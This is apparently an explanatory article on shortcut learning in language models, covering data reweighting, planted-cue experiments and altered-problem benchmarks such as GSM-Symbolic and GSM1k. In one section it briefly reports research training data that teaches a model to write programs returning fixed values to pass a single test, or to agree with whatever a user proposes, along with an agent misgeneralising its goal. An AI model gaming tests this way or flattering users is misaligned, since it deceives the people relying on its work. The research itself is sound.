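# Selecting and reweighting training data to make language-model reasoning robust under distribution shift

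## Shortcuts, distribution shift and the weighted training objective

A language model is a neural network that predicts text piece by piece. Developers train it to solve reasoning problems, such as arithmetic word problems or logic puzzles, by giving it many examples with solutions. A model can do well in this training without learning the intended method, by relying on some feature of the wording that correlates with the right answer in the training data. Its accuracy then falls on problems where that correlation no longer holds. Some remedies change the training data instead of the model, by dropping some examples, weighting some more heavily than others, or adding new ones.

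### What a shortcut is

In school arithmetic, many problems that call for addition contain the word "altogether", as in "Tom has 3 marbles and Ann has 5. How many do they have altogether?" A pupil or a model that adds whenever the word appears will often be right. But adding gives 9 for "A van makes 3 trips with 6 chairs each time. How many chairs does it carry altogether?", and the correct answer is 18. Powell and Fuchs (2018), in *Effective word-problem instruction*, warn teachers against such keyword rules because the rules frequently produce wrong answers.

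A shortcut is a rule that predicts the answer from a cue that correlates with the answer in the training data but does not determine it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) adds the condition that a shortcut must work on new data of the same kind as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. Ordinary testing uses the first kind of data, so it exposes rules that fail on both kinds but misses shortcuts.

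An example is aligned if the shortcut gives the right answer, as in the marble problem, and conflicting if it gives the wrong one, as in the van problem. A group is a subset of the data defined by both the answer and the cue. If every problem needs either addition or multiplication, and either contains "altogether" or does not, there are four groups, two aligned and two conflicting.

The cue can be relevant to the task. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "good" in "This movie is not good". A reader needs the word to judge the sentiment, but it is not enough on its own. The same holds for "altogether", which tells the reader that the question asks for a total. Deleting it from every problem would therefore remove useful information along with the shortcut.

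Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, showed that solvers of the time relied on shortcuts. They built a solver that had no access to word order and tested it on a problem about delivering 3 letters at every house to 8 houses. The solver put all its attention on the word "every" and correctly multiplied. When they changed the problem so that John delivered 24 letters in all and the question asked for the number of houses, the solver multiplied again and answered 72. They also deleted the question from the test problems, leaving only the story. The best ordinary solver still answered 64.4% of one benchmark and 77.7% of another correctly, compared with 82.2% and 88.7% when the question was included.

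Those solvers are outdated. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, reports that recent models do exceptionally well on standard word problems but still make mistakes when the real-world context matters. So "altogether" is an illustration here, not a failure to expect from a current model. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the continuing dispute over how far the strongest systems reason at all.

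### Why a correct example can teach the wrong rule

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the solution to an example. For a language model the loss on example $i$, written $\ell_i$, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the written solution, built up over its tokens (the words and word fragments that the model reads and writes). Standard training minimises the average over all $N$ examples:

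$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. The training algorithm repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite the gradient, because the loss falls fastest that way.

The formula does not account for how the model arrives at an answer. On the marble problem, the loss falls equally well whether the model ties "altogether" more firmly to addition or learns to recognise two quantities being joined, because both routes give 8. The label is correct, so searching for wrong labels will not remove the example. Searching for high losses will not remove it either, since examples of this sort reduce the training loss efficiently, as Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning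 in Language Models*.

Training data can distinguish between two rules only if it includes examples on which they predict different labels. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons on images where the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Location and shape predicted the label equally well, so the intended rule could not be identified from the training images. The network learned to use location, and its accuracy dropped to chance once the objects moved.

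Careful labelling and clean problem generation do not prevent shortcuts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, an early language model, on logic puzzles that list some facts and if-then rules and ask whether a statement follows. A program computed every label exactly. But a statement is easier to prove when there are more rules, so the number of rules predicts the answer. Among puzzles with 80 rules, 92.7% had the answer "true". BERT relied on this count. It scored at least 95.5% at every depth of reasoning on new puzzles from the same generator, but only 57.3% on six-step puzzles that a different generator drew from the same space, although Zhang and colleagues had shown by construction that a network of this design can solve them all. Because the cue comes from logic itself, it is hard to see how more careful data collection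 would have avoided it.

### Three ways the data can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes each input by its attributes, one of which is the answer, and classifies shifts by how the frequencies of those attributes differ between training and test. The paper studies images, but its classification also applies to word problems.

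The correlation between cue and answer can change between training and test data. "Altogether" might go with addition in 90% of the training problems that contain it but in only half of the test problems that do. Children face a similar change as they move up through school. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, keywords help first graders choose between adding and subtracting more than half of the time. The researcher Sarah Powell told the outlet that keywords fail 90% of the time on multi-step problems.

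The mix of groups can change even when the link between cue and answer does not. For example, if one in a hundred training problems contains "altogether" but half of the test problems do, the model has trained on few examples of a kind that is common in the test. *Change is Hard* (2023) divides this kind of shift into cases where attributes are rare in training and cases where answers are rare in training.

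Finally, test problems can fall outside the training range, with more reasoning steps, larger numbers or kinds of wording absent from the training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, sort these departures into changes of task, length and format. A new test often combines several of these with a change in correlation, so a drop in accuracy alone does not show which change caused it.

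### Weighting the loss

Reweighting gives each example a weight $w_i$ and minimises

$$L_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

The weight also multiplies the example's gradient, so an example with weight 2 affects the parameters as if it appeared in the training set twice. Selection is the special case in which every $w_i$ is either 1 (keep) or 0 (drop). If $k$ examples remain, the weighted loss is their average loss multiplied by $k/N$, a constant that does not change which parameters minimize the loss. Cao and colleagues let weights take any value from 0 to 1, while other methods allow weights above 1. Sampling training examples with probability proportional to their weights, and leaving the loss unweighted, has the same effect on average.

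The standard way to choose weights in statistics is importance weighting, which sets each example's weight to the ratio of its density in the test distribution to its density in the training distribution. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) describes how importance weighting reduces learning under shift to estimating that ratio from a finite sample.

An invented training set of 1,000 problems contains 450 additions with the word "altogether", 450 multiplications without it, and 50 problems in each of the two conflicting groups (additions without the word and multiplications with it). In the test set, all four groups are equally common. The rule "add if the word appears, otherwise multiply" is right on 90% of the training set and 50% of the test set. The importance weight is 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, for an aligned example and 0.25/0.05, or 5, for a conflicting one. With these weights, each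 group has a total weight of 250, and the shortcut is right on only 50% of the weighted training set. The same method handles a change of mix, which also changes only the proportions of existing groups.

Selection can also equalize the proportions, but it wastes more data because it would have to drop 400 problems from each aligned group and train on the 200 that remain. Zhang and colleagues could avoid shrinking their data only because they had a generator. They produced about 5.6 million puzzles and kept a tenth, chosen so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer for puzzles with up to 80 rules. Accuracy on the six-step puzzles from the other generator rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. The model still failed on many of these puzzles, probably because other cues remained. Balancing several cues at once takes much more data. For one combination of values, they estimated that they would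 need at least 5.5 times the data to balance a single cue and 55.6 times to balance three together.

### What a weight cannot replace

If the invented training set had no multiplications with "altogether", their weight would be 0.25/0, which is undefined, and there would be no examples to apply it to. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) shows in general that, with exact weights, the expected weighted training loss equals the expected test loss for every classifier if the training distribution gives some probability to everything that can occur in the test. Otherwise, the weighted loss is always too low, because the missing cases contribute nothing to it.

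Reweighting therefore cannot correct for most shifts beyond the training range. A model trained only on weighted data may still get the missing cases right if the rule it learned happens to extend to them. Fang and colleagues give one toy problem where it does and another where weighting fails completely. Their own method also trains on the few validation examples that lie outside the training range.

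Reweighting can also fail when a correlation changes between training and test data. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives the example of a training set in which every square is red, every ellipse is yellow and every heart is blue. Because no training example breaks this pattern, such as a blue square, no set of weights can favour shape over colour.

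Adding new data can be very effective when the training set has no relevant examples to reweight. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other shifted the positions in the string. Two operations in a row make four possible ordered pairs. Models trained on three of these pairs reproduced the full worked solution for the fourth 0.01% of the time, against 100% for the pairs they had seen. Further training in which about 0.015% of the data came from the unseen pair was enough for the models to generalise to it quickly. However, this experiment left out a single combination in a tiny artificial language, and nobody can list the wordings missing from a training set in ordinary English so completely.

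Weighting can also fail when every group is possible under the training distribution but some are very rare. Both of Zhang and colleagues' generators could in theory produce any puzzle in the space, so the condition in Fang and colleagues' proof held, but BERT still failed under ordinary unweighted training. Correcting this with weights would have been hard, because puzzles typical of one generator may hardly ever appear in a finite sample from the other. If a conflicting group in the invented set had 5 members instead of 50, each would need a weight of 50, and those five problems would carry a quarter of the total weight. A large model can memorise five problems, which brings their loss so close to zero that even multiplied by 50 it adds almost nothing to the training objective.

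### Where examples enter training

The formulas above apply to supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, where training makes the written solution to each problem more probable. Preference training uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and it raises that answer's probability relative to the other's. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model to these choices and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

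In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes passing solutions more probable. The data to select or weight are now the problems and the model's own attempts. Cao and colleagues criticize reinforcement learning from human feedback for rewarding correct answers and so leaving shortcuts in place when they happen to succeed. This criticism applies more closely to verifiable rewards, because a checker that looks only at the final answer rewards every route to it equally, whereas a human judge can at least read the steps.

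### Methods by available information

Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods across more than 85,000 trained image models and found no easy way to pick the best method in advance. Practitioners do know in advance what information they have, and this rules out many methods. Of the options below, only generating new problems can supply examples of a group that is missing from the training data.

| What the practitioner has | What it allows | Main risk |
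|---|---|---|
| Group labels | Balance the groups by dropping or weighting examples, or use Group DRO, which moves weight to the group with the highest loss | A cue that nobody labelled stays in the data |
| No labels | Train a first model, then raise the weight of the examples it gets wrong | Hard and mislabelled examples look like conflicting ones |
| A trusted validation set (small, held out and free of the shortcut) | Select or weight examples by their influence, an estimate of how much each one changes the loss on that set | The set may be too small or miss part of the test range |
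| The means to generate new problems | Add counterfactual variants, copies with one feature changed and the answer recomputed | The generator may bring in a cue of its own |
| A reward checker | Select or weight problems during reinforcement learning | A shortcut that reaches the right answer earns the full reward |

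## Building training data with a known shortcut

Researchers don't know every cue that correlates with the answer in ordinary training data, so they can't be certain which examples are aligned and which are conflicting. They avoid this problem by adding a known shortcut to the data. They then know how often the cue points to the right answer, and they can test the model on problems where it points to the wrong one.

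### Planting the cue

The experimenter starts with a rule that gives the correct answer to every problem and picks a cue that does not determine that answer. They then set the agreement rate, the share of training examples on which the cue points to the right answer. They also hold out two test sets, one of aligned examples, where the cue points to the right answer, and one of conflicting examples, where it points to a wrong one.

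One way to create a shortcut is to filter existing data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) took restaurant reviews with sentiment scores from 0 to 4 and kept those that mention ambiance only if they scored 3 or 4, and the others only if they scored 2 or lower. The test set reversed this correlation. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a similar filter on the same reviews, with 4,038 examples for training and 4,279 counter-examples for testing. Filtering keeps the text natural, but reviews that mention ambiance may also differ in length or in the kind of restaurant, and the model could learn to use those differences instead.

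Experimenters can also insert the cue as extra text. They can then pose the same problem with and without the cue, so that any systematic difference in the answers comes from the cue. They also choose how visible to make it. Wichers and colleagues tagged each review with the topics it mentioned, because the tags made the shortcut easier to learn.

### A worked example with 90% agreement

Suppose 1,000 training problems each ask whether two numbers add up to more than 100, and the answer is yes for half of them. The experimenter puts "Please note" in front of 450 of the yes problems and 50 of the no problems.

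| | Answer is yes | Answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| "Please note" present | 450 (aligned) | 50 (conflicting) |
| "Please note" absent | 50 (conflicting) | 450 (aligned) |

A model that uses only the cue answers yes whenever it sees those words. The four groups are the same sizes as in the earlier "altogether" example, so this model again scores 90% on new problems from the same source and 50% on problems where a coin flip decides whether the words appear. By definition, it scores 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones. A model that cannot add and guesses would score about 50% on both, so a score far below 50% on conflicting examples is strong evidence of a shortcut.

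Most models will fall somewhere in between. If $A$ is a model's accuracy on aligned examples and $C$ its accuracy on conflicting ones, its accuracy on a test set with agreement rate $p$ is

$$\text{Acc}(p) = pA + (1-p)C$$

A model that adds correctly on 70% of problems and follows the cue on the other 30% has $A = 100\%$ and $C = 70\%$, so it scores 97% on the ordinary test and 85% when the cue is random. The ordinary test therefore hides most of the problem. The gap $A - C$ measures reliance on the cue better than $C$ alone, because a model that has no shortcut but is weak at addition could also score 70% on conflicting examples, and it would score about 70% on aligned examples too.

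An ordinary test set of 1,000 problems would contain only about 100 conflicting ones. If the true accuracy on those 100 is 70%, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points. A separate test set of 1,000 conflicting problems reduces the standard error to about 1.4 points.

### Right labels and wrong labels

The worked example is label-preserving, meaning that every label is right but the cue agrees with the labels too often. In a label-corrupting design, some training labels follow the cue and are wrong. Papers often call both "spurious correlations", although they pose different problems for the model.

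Suppose the experimenter instead adds "Please note" at random, so that the cue agrees with the true answer on 500 of the 1,000 problems. The experimenter then changes the labels of 400 of the other 500 problems to match the cue.

| | Label-preserving | Label-corrupting |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels that match the cue | 900 | 900 |
| Training labels that match the true rule | 1,000 | 600 |
| Correctly labelled problems on which the cue is wrong | 100 | 100 |

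In the label-preserving set, addition fits the training data better than the cue does. If the model still follows the cue, it has learned an easier rule that fits worse, which is a failure of generalisation. In the label-corrupting set, the cue fits better, so a model that follows it has learned the rule that best matches its labels. For the model to answer correctly, its answers would have to differ from 400 of those labels, so correcting them would help in this set.

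The ordinary test also no longer reliably measures how well a model adds, because new problems from the label-corrupting source carry wrong labels too. A model that adds perfectly would score only 60% on those problems. A remedy that works would therefore lower the score on the ordinary test, and only a test set with correct labels would show the improvement.

Wichers and colleagues used both designs. In their label-preserving task, a user proposes a solution to a greatest-common-divisor problem, and the training response praises the user and then works through the problem. The user is right in every training example, so every response is correct, but the model can also learn to agree with whatever the user proposes. Wichers and colleagues test for this by measuring how often the model confirms a wrong solution. In their label-corrupting task, the training responses are short programs that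 return a fixed value to pass the one test case in the prompt and fail on other inputs. If all the training responses are such programs, a model that writes them has learned what the data demonstrate. Cao and colleagues tested SART, their training method, on synthetic rules that also appear to be label-corrupting, since they state that 70% of the training data follow the shortcut rule and 30% the true rule.

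Research on AI alignment makes a similar distinction between specification gaming, where the designer's specification is flawed, and goal misgeneralisation, where the specification is correct but the system still learns the wrong goal (Shah, Varma and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022). *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent that is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin. The agent learns to go to the end of the level instead, because the two goals coincided in training. Behaviour alone may not reveal which kind of failure has occurred, since a misspecified reward can produce similar failures (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). To tell them apart, one has to look at how the experimenter made the labels or the reward.

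### Checking what the model learned

Training on data with a planted cue does not always make a model rely on that cue, but it did in one run reported by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Spurious Tool Use*. They used reinforcement learning to train agents that could search the web or run Python code, using 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. In this run, a tag that looked like a web-index entry preceded every factual question. After training, the same tag raised the rate of searches by 39.2 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that do not call for a search. Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so checking only final answers would have missed most of the effect.

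When Yang and colleagues put a Python-notebook header in front of the mathematics problems instead, it had no comparable effect on factual questions, and the rate of Python calls changed by −0.3 points on those from the training source. They suggest that the agent had learned to use search but not Python, since its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions during training but stayed flat on mathematics. The meaning of the cue also mattered, as code-related tags on the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. A model may therefore show no shortcut because it never learned the behaviour that the cue could have triggered.

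A control model helps separate the effect of the cue from the other effects of training. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to rate image quality. They left the images and human ratings unchanged and added a cue to the prompt, such as a "preliminary rating" of 4.50 or 1.50. For one copy of the model, the higher rating went with good images and the lower with bad ones on about 90% of the training set. For the control copy, they shuffled the same cues across the images. They measured how well each copy's ratings matched the human ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When they reversed the cues at test time, the copy trained on the shortcut scored −0.011 and the control scored 0.817.

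The untrained model already followed such hints and scored −0.315 when they were reversed. Training on the shortcut raised that score to −0.011, so anyone who compared only these two scores might have concluded that the training made the model more robust.

Their results also show why deleting the cue is a weak test. In another run, the cue was whether a neutral sentence appeared once or eight times. Without the added sentence, the shortcut-trained copy scored 0.827, about the same as its control, but it fell to 0.594 when the cue was reversed. Image rating is fairly different from textual reasoning, but the same controls would work for word problems.

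The training data may also contain cues that nobody planted. In Zhang and colleagues' logic puzzles, the number of rules predicted the answer, and *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports strong correlations between superficial features and the answers in a generated logic dataset. To weaken these correlations, the paper turns provable problems into unprovable ones by removing facts or rules until the statement no longer follows, then adds other rules to keep the complexity similar. An experimenter can look for such cues before training by correlating simple features, such as problem length, with the label.

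### Scale AI's comparison of training methods

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Scale AI, May 2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues planted cues in data for much larger models. They used models already trained to follow instructions, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. They compared supervised fine-tuning with two forms of preference training.

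Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, its loss is

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability a frozen reference model gives it, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single responses, each marked desirable or undesirable. Its loss function draws on Kahneman and Tversky's psychological theory of gains and losses.

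Shuieh and colleagues planted two kinds of pattern. In what they call feature ambiguity, the preferred response always contains an unnecessary word or other feature and the rejected one never does. In distributional narrowness, the correct answers come from an artificially small range. They made nine training sets: four for questions about a passage, two for mathematics and three for instructions with constraints such as a word limit. Each set had two versions, one with the pattern in 10% of the data and one with it in 90%. They trained three models on every version with each of three methods, producing 162 checkpoints.

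Both mathematics sets drew on GSM8K. In one, correct solutions had to contain "the", "number" or "in". In the other, every correct answer lay between 1 and 5. The appendix gives these accuracies, averaged over the three model sizes:

| Planted pattern | Method | 10% of data | 90% of data | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required words | Supervised | 55.1% | 56.7% | +1.6 |
| Required words | DPO | 77.5% | 78.1% | +0.6 |
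| Required words | KTO | 80.2% | 80.7% | +0.5 |
| Answers from 1 to 5 | Supervised | 53.8% | 64.3% | +10.5 |
| Answers from 1 to 5 | DPO | 78.7% | 77.9% | −0.8 |
| Answers from 1 to 5 | KTO | 80.0% | 75.1% | −4.9 |

Accuracy rose with the larger share in 11 of the 18 comparisons between individual models. The largest rise was in the 70-billion-parameter model under supervised fine-tuning on the restricted answers, from 62.2% to 75.8%. The largest fall was in the 8-billion-parameter model under KTO on the same data, from 81.0% to 75.2%.

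These figures are weak evidence that the models resisted the shortcut. In the required-words set, the cue appears in the solution, not the problem. A model can learn to write "the" in every solution and still do the arithmetic correctly, so learning the cue need not lower its accuracy. A more direct test would check whether the model prefers a wrong solution that contains the word to a correct one that doesn't.

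The restricted-answer set should be more revealing, since a model that answered only from 1 to 5 would fail on many ordinary problems. But in the example Shuieh and colleagues print, the original answer is 20 and an extra instruction tells the model to divide it by 20. The label is correct, but the model may have learned to give small answers only when it sees such an instruction.

In the Scale AI study, 10% means that a tenth of the data shows the pattern, and within that tenth the pattern may still predict the preferred response perfectly. This differs from the agreement rate in the worked example, where 50% would make the cue useless. The study has no run at 0%, so it cannot show whether the smaller percentage already did harm. It also has no separate aligned and conflicting tests.

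Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference training can be relatively robust in mathematics, where DPO and KTO scored higher than supervised fine-tuning. But supervised fine-tuning used three passes over the data, while the other two used one, and its learning rate was about seven times that of DPO and four times that of KTO. Its lower scores may therefore come from heavier training that moved the models further from their starting point.

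There is also a theoretical reason not to count on DPO. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains how DPO learns to rely on a cue, using a simplified model that scores responses by a weighted sum of their features. The cue can predict the winner directly, because preferred responses contain it more often, or indirectly, because it correlates with differences in real quality. Both effects depend only on the distribution of the data, so collecting more pairs from the same source does not remove them. Feature ambiguity introduces the direct effect.

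Outside mathematics, supervised fine-tuning had the highest accuracy on most of the passage-question sets, but it also had the study's largest drop. In one set, where the preferred response was always "no answer", raising the share from 10% to 90% cut its accuracy from 46.5% to 10.8%, while DPO's fell only from 30.9% to 28.4%. The study's description leaves unclear whether those labels were right because the passages did not answer the questions, or wrong because the experimenters had replaced valid answers. If they were wrong, the models learned what they were taught. Two of the three instruction sets provide little evidence about shortcuts, because nearly all of their accuracies were close to zero at both percentages.

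### How the gap grows with prevalence

In the ACL 2026 workshop paper *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct and Llama 3.2 1B at a range of shortcut ratios. At each ratio, Singh compared accuracy on a test set where the shortcut works with accuracy on one without it. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the results may not carry over to multi-step reasoning.

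With capitalisation as the cue for sentiment, Llama's accuracy on the shortcut-free test fell from 93.2% with no planted bias to 49.0%, about chance, at a 99% ratio. Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. Other cues had smaller effects. At 99%, a speaker's name or label in front of the review left gaps between the two test sets of 14.0 points for Llama and 11.5 for Gemma. Word overlap between the sentences, a cue that occurs naturally in inference data, left gaps of 15.0 and 13.0. Because the shortcut-free test omits the cue rather than reversing it, these gaps may understate how much the models relied on it, as deleting the cue did in Li and colleagues' experiment.

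Singh also looked inside the models with linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property from a network's internal activity. At each layer he trained one probe to detect the correct label and another to detect the cue. Each probe has a direction, $u$ for the label and $v$ for the cue, and his measure, CDRE, is how closely the two line up:

$$\text{CDRE} = \frac{|u \cdot v|}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

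A CDRE of 0 means the directions are perpendicular, and 1 means they lie on the same line. In the later layers, CDRE was around 0.3 for capitalisation and closer to 0.1 for the speaker prefix, although the probes detected the prefix almost perfectly. A model can therefore encode a cue without depending on it heavily.

Singh proposes CDRE as a guide to when a remedy will work. He added a training penalty that pushes the two directions apart, and shortcut-free accuracy rose for capitalisation and word overlap but not for the speaker prefix. The evidence for this use of CDRE is less secure. In his plots for Llama, CDRE is roughly 0.1 to 0.15 for both word overlap and the speaker prefix, yet the penalty helped only with word overlap. All four reported improvements, across two models and two tasks, are exactly 10.0 points, which is an odd coincidence. The paper also gives two different baselines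 for capitalisation on Llama at the 99% ratio, 69.6% in the comparison of remedies and 49.0% elsewhere. Both are well below the 93.2% that Llama reached without the shortcut, but the size of the drop needs replication.

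## Testing a model on altered reasoning problems

People who evaluate someone else's model usually cannot see its training data, so unlike an experimenter who plants a cue, they have to guess which shortcut to test for. They can take problems that the model solves, change them in a controlled way and check whether it still solves them. The change should break the suspected shortcut without making the problem harder in any other way. Most disputes about these tests are over whether the change also made the problem harder in other ways.

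Many of the tests start from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Because the set is public and popular, later models may well have been trained on copies of its problems.

### Gap and consistency

The simplest score is accuracy on the altered problems. The gap is accuracy on the original problems minus accuracy on the altered ones. Consistency is the share of problems solved in their original form that the model also solves in their altered form.

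Two models can have the same gap but different consistency. In this invented test of ten problems, both models solve the first eight originals:

| Problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, both models | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Altered, model A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Altered, model B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |

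Each model scores 80% on the ten original problems and 60% on the altered versions, a gap of 20 points. Model A fails the altered versions of two problems it had solved and gains none, so its consistency is 6/8, or 75%. Model B fails four it had solved and gains two, so its consistency is 4/8, or 50%. The gap subtracts gains from losses, so it reflects only two of model B's four losses.

A model can have low consistency without having memorised anything, because many models generate text partly at random and may solve a problem once and fail the same problem the next time. Running the original problems twice shows how much inconsistency to expect from randomness alone.

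Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, combine accuracy on the unaltered problems (Acc) with the consistency ratio (CR) in a memorisation score:

$$\text{LiMem} = \text{Acc} \times (1 - \text{CR}) = \frac{\text{correct} - \text{consistently correct}}{\text{total}}$$

Model A scores 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and model B scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The score is not very informative unless accuracy is high, since a model that solves no problems also scores 0.

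Some tests make several variants of each problem. *VAR-MATH* (2025), for example, turns 86 of 100 competition problems into 439 variants, about five each. A strict score would count a problem only if the model solves every variant. A model that solves each of five variants with probability 0.95, independently of the others, solves all five 77% of the time, while a model with probability 0.80 does so 33% of the time. Neither model in this calculation uses a shortcut, yet the weaker one looks far less robust. *FormInv* (2026) makes the general point that a consistency score largely repeats the ranking by ordinary accuracy unless it takes accuracy into account.

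### New numbers and newly written problems

A model that has seen a problem in training may recall its answer or copy the steps of its solution. Changing the names and numbers makes the recalled answer wrong. The marble problem from earlier might become "Priya has 14 marbles and Leo has 8", and its answer would change from 8 to 22.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates of this kind and generated 50 versions of each. Every template sets a range for each number and adds conditions, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Gemma2-9b-it, a small open model, fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%.

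Harder arithmetic could also cause such a drop, because the new versions have more three-digit answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a solution takes four equations and any error makes the answer wrong, 95.7% of solutions would be correct on GSM8K and 93.4% on the new versions. By this rough estimate, arithmetic accounts for about two of the eight points.

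The gaps in scores may also be due to chance. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov object that a score on only 100 original problems is uncertain, and that the gaps are not statistically significant once a test accounts for this. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from their critics' assumptions but reject the assumptions. They argue that a model that truly understood a problem would solve either every renamed version of it or none, so any variation between versions is a sign of weakness. This argument is about consistency, so it can hold even if the average gap is zero.

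The models saw eight worked GSM8K examples in a fixed format before each question, and this strict formatting may also lower some models' scores. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) therefore tests 20 of the open models with reworded prompts. The originally reported figures for the small models also seem to contain a copying error. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version both have exactly 25.6% on the new versions of the questions, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original questions, and several other pairs match in the same way.

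Templates can only vary problems that already exist. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K. In one of them, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each, and the model must find the selling price per share that would give Lee a $24 profit ($44). A lower score on GSM1k than on GSM8K would suggest that the model had memorised GSM8K problems or adapted to their style.

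This inference depends on the two sets being equally hard. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. In their tests, people asked to solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k. Other people tried to pick out the one new problem among five and succeeded 21.83% of the time, against 20% by chance. Two models that predate GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets, but such early models solve so few of these problems that a gap would be hard to detect.

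The models with the largest drops scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, which suggests memorisation, but the relationship was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). Even the affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but still got more than half of GSM1k right.

*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a GSM1k gap is equally consistent with memorisation, an uncontrolled difference in difficulty, and habits fitted to the wording of GSM8K. The human results are evidence against a large difference in difficulty, but they don't distinguish between the other two explanations. The leading models of 2024 had little or no gap, which is also ambiguous. Either their developers had kept GSM8K out of the training data, or the models could solve such problems without recalling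 them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the latter because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap, and it seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the data for just one model.

### Irrelevant clauses

In most school math problems, you need every number to get the answer. A model can therefore do well by finding an operation for each number, but this shortcut fails when a problem includes an irrelevant clause. GSM-NoOp, a variant of GSM-Symbolic, adds such clauses. In one of its problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

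Adding an irrelevant sentence greatly reduced the accuracy of 2024 models. o1-preview fell from 92.7% on the ordinary GSM-Symbolic versions to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) had found the same weakness in older models, which often used the number in the irrelevant sentence.

Some of these clauses are less clearly irrelevant than the one about small kiwis. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a careful reader might think the "if" means to subtract the donated items, as o1-preview and o1-mini both did. In such cases, the model may be interpreting the problem reasonably rather than taking a shortcut.

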